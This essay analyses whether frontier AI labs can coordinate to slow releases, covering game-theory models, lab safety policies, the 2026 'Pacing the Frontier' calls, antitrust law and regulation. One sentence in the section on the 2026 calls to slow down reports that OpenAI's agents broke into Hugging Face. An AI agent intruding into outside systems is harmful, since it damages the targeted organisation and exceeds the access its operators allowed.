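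The model's conclusion about the order of access is convincing, and it depends mainly on a patch taking more steps than an exploit. The model is much less useful for working out how long a particular lab should wait, and it includes only one lab.

Adding a rival would change the result in two ways. If the rival released a similar model to everyone, waiting would cost the first lab more, because it would start to lose customers. Waiting would also protect defenders less, because attackers could use the rival's model. Both effects give the first lab a reason to stop waiting as soon as the rival releases, so the least patient lab would determine the length of defenders' head start.

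## What would make it safe for a lab to wait?

Better information about what its rivals will do may be enough to make it safe for a lab to wait. In Choi and colleagues' example with a 60 to 40 split of the later market, a firm rushes only because it expects the other to rush, so convincing it otherwise stops the rush. With a 70 to 30 split, a firm gains by releasing early whatever its rival does, so no promise will stop it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and only something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine or an enforceable contract, can prevent the rush.

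Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the labs in the second case. That may be right for a year-long slowdown, in which a lab could lose its place at the frontier. The first case seems more likely for a delay of a few weeks, which sets a lab back fairly little, and promises then have a better chance of working.

### Promises that depend on rivals

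OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its requirements after a rival's dangerous release only if it meets several conditions. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The clause covers the strength of safeguards, not release dates or the length of tests.

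If two labs both followed this rule, neither could lead the other to lower its standards, because each would have to stay above the other. A third lab without such a rule could lead both to lower their standards almost to its own level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 24 February, sets conditions for delaying a model. Its main commitments apply to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will hold the model back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model is careful, it will also delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

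Neither commitment applies when a close rival is careless, which is when a lab has most reason to fear waiting. If OpenAI is unsure about a rival, it has to keep its safeguards, because it can drop them only after confirming that the rival lacks them. Anthropic has to wait only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and it acknowledges that it often won't have enough information. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit it to doing so.

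Anthropic's previous policy promised safeguards regardless of what other labs did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one argument for dropping this promise was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since doing so could trigger an expensive pause. The promise was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee who worked on the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy already let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

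The three-lab example shows how such promises affect rivals. Suppose lab A must choose before it sees what labs B and C do, and that B makes a public promise that everyone believes. The table shows how likely an early release by C must be before A should release early too. (In the first column, B is as likely to release early as C.)

| Penalty for waiting | B promises nothing | B promises to wait | B promises to wait unless C releases early |
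|---|---|---|---|
| A lab alone in last place loses 5 | 0.63 | Waiting always pays | 0.40 |
| Any lab slower than any rival loses 5 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the top row, B's unconditional promise to wait is enough to end the rush. Neither A nor C can be alone in last place while B waits, so neither has a reason to hurry, and B loses nothing by keeping its promise.

A conditional promise from B can have the opposite effect. B might have held out if C released early, but now it will follow C and leave A alone in last place. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that C will release early, A should now release early too, although it would have waited if B had said nothing. In the bottom row, the conditional promise helps because B has at least ruled out going first.

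If all three labs make the conditional promise and believe each other, nobody goes first and each earns 10. These clauses are therefore much safer when every lab adopts them than when only one does. Each lab also needs a way to tell whether another has broken its promise, because a false alarm could start the rush the clauses were meant to prevent.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement.

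Although the statement didn't commit any lab to slowing down, it could have changed what labs expected of each other, because each learned that senior people at its rivals wanted the option. An earlier appeal gives little reason for optimism, though. A 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

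In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

- Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
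- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed on its own to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Embedded evaluators could provide the evidence that both labs' conditional promises depend on. But a rival gains confidence only if it learns what the evaluators found, which it wouldn't if they reported only to the lab's own board or to a regulator.

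Elon Musk also supported Amodei but had a different kind of slowdown in mind. According to Outlook India, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would give the public more time to prepare, but it would also leave the labs racing internally, where their rivals can see less.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as voluntary and said it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Audits might reassure rivals, but a lab that can leave without penalty can still speed up when it feels threatened.

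In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed up with principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken. Amodei also described how careful behaviour can spread through hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually take more interest in the practice afterwards. If that works, it changes the payoffs as well as the expectations, because a lab that waits loses fewer researchers.

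In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critique from December, Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front, partly to set an example, because it also pushes rivals to go faster. He adds that a lab could set the same example from second place.

### Can restraint last without a contract?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two firms that care only about profit would keep AI development to a safe pace. Each firm chooses how fast to improve its technology, up to a maximum speed, and can change speed, stop or restart at any time. (In *Racing to Ruin*, where delayed news about a rival can keep both firms racing, a firm that stops can't restart.) Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' maximum speed. Once the leading firm's technology is more advanced than safety research can handle, a disaster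 could end both firms' profits forever.

A firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B its rival's. So α measures how much a firm gains by advancing and β how much it loses when its rival does. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' maximum speed, and let λ be the yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety. If that risk is constant, there are three cases:

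- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), keeping pace with safety isn't an equilibrium, because both firms earn more by racing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens isn't.

The lower limit compares the danger with what each firm gains when both speed up. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up all of α while its rival keeps advancing.

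Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 0.5, β is 0.45, g is 0.5, and future profits are discounted by 10% a year. The limits are then 2.5% and 25% a year. Between them, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. At a risk of 10%, keeping pace is worth 13.3 years of current profit to each firm, and racing is worth 6.7. But a firm that is sure its rival will always race should race too.

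The threat of a race deters each firm from speeding up. If one does, the other follows, and the first loses more from the race than it gained from its short lead. The firms don't need a contract, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

Firms often can't see this until a new model comes out. With the same invented numbers, the paper's formula gives the longest lag between developing a capability and deploying it at which restraint can hold:

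| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| 2% | Restraint never holds |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 3.8 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it. In this example, a lag that long would make restraint impossible at a 3% risk but not at 5%. Long private testing makes each release safer, but it can also undermine restraint by giving rivals more reason to suspect that the lab has something better in reserve. Continuing research while holding back releases, as Musk suggested, would increase that suspicion.

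*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests embedded evaluators as a remedy, because they could reveal a lab's progress before it deploys anything. Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race model seems to count against this, since making progress public shortens the race on average. But a patent race ends at the first disclosure, so a firm that sees its rival getting close can only try to beat it. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the contest continues, and a firm can respond to a rival that speeds up. Frontier labs are closer to this case, because they can follow a rival's launch with one of their own.

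Faster safety research also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the limits fall to 1% and 10%, so restraint becomes possible at lower levels of risk. A lab might therefore benefit from sharing its safety research with a rival, since this makes it easier for the rival to stay within safe limits.

In the model, the two firms agree on the size of the risk, but real labs disagree about it. If one lab put the risk at 2% and the other at 10%, the first would prefer to race whatever the second did, and the second would have no way to stop it. Visibility doesn't guarantee restraint either, because in the version of the model with hidden progress, both firms could still race, whatever the lag.

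### Can competitors legally agree to wait?

An enforceable agreement to wait would change labs' incentives instead of relying on their promises, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but they usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. A joint decision to hold back new models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

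Felstead applies this to Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal under which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others. They then stop developing similar models until the developer has dealt with the problem. The legal risk depends on what holds the scheme together:

| How the pause works | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|
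| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab has a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate |
| The labs agree with each other to pause | High |
| A law requires the pause | Very low |

The features that would make labs trust a pause, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence in 1978, when a society of engineers claimed that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. A court might be more lenient because the risk from AI is catastrophic, but a lab that lost could owe three times the damages it caused.

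This suspicion is reasonable because firms allowed to agree on release dates for safety could use the same meetings to keep useful products off the market. In the earlier example of two firms entering a market, their combined profit was highest if one never entered. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI labs and prefers a narrow one with conditions. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several respondents have asked the agencies to protect joint safety work.

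Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support, according to The Indian Express. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead thinks the company's lawyers might have good reason to advise against signing such an agreement.

### Do existing laws give labs more time?

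A law can stop a rush even if the labs don't trust each other. In the three-lab example, a lab gains 3 by releasing early when both its rivals do, so a fine of more than 3 for early release makes waiting the best choice whatever the others do. The laws governments had passed by late 2026 require less than that.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by its release date | $1 million per violation |
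| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

None of these laws requires a minimum testing period or a regulator's approval before release. California's deadline would prohibit a gap like the 42 days between Grok 4's release and its safety report, if the model exceeded the law's computing threshold. But a lab could meet the deadline by writing the report faster instead of testing longer.

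The American fines are also too small to change a lab's mind about a delay that might cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The European fine could be large enough, since a company with yearly revenue of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion.

The main American labs have to follow the same rules in each place. This matters because a rule that slowed only one of them, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic did, would give the others an advantage. Their obligations aren't identical, however. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, xAI accepted only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

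Anthropic wants stronger rules. Its proposal, as described by The Decoder, would make large developers publish a risk report every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator, with a rating and assignment system to stop them from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Rivals would have better information about each other, but reports every six months are too infrequent to settle questions about a launch next week. Felstead suggests that Congress could instead order developers to stop when a model reaches a specified danger level. This would also largely remove the problem with competition law, though he saw no sign that such a law was coming.

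### What about labs that don't take part?

American labs may fear that Chinese labs would overtake them during a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on Amodei's September essay, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

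Their lead over Chinese labs gives American labs some time to wait. If American labs halved their speed and Chinese labs kept theirs, the average gap of seven months would close after 14 months. It might take longer, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from. But the gap has sometimes been only four months, and a gap that size would close after eight.

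An agreement to wait can survive one outsider. Suppose one of the three labs in the example is certain to release early. If only a lab alone in last place loses customers, the other two can still wait, provided each thinks the other is at least 60% likely to. If a lab loses customers to any faster rival, the outsider makes both of them rush. A cheap open-weight model four months behind the frontier probably still lets a lab selling the best model available wait, but makes a lab whose own model is only slightly better than the open-weight one rush.

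Others worry about the labs that do take part. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's calls for regulation. A trailing lab that stopped at the same time as the leader would remain behind, so it has less reason to sign an agreement to pause and more reason to break it.

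*Cooperating against Catastrophe* avoids this problem. In its cooperative equilibrium, the leader slows down while the follower continues at full speed until they are level, and then both move at the same pace. Slowing down therefore erases the leader's lead instead of protecting it. The leader accepts this only if safety research isn't too far behind; otherwise the wait is too long and it prefers to keep racing. A real agreement on these terms would answer Karpf's objection, but the leading lab would have to tell its shareholders that it was waiting for its competitors to catch up.
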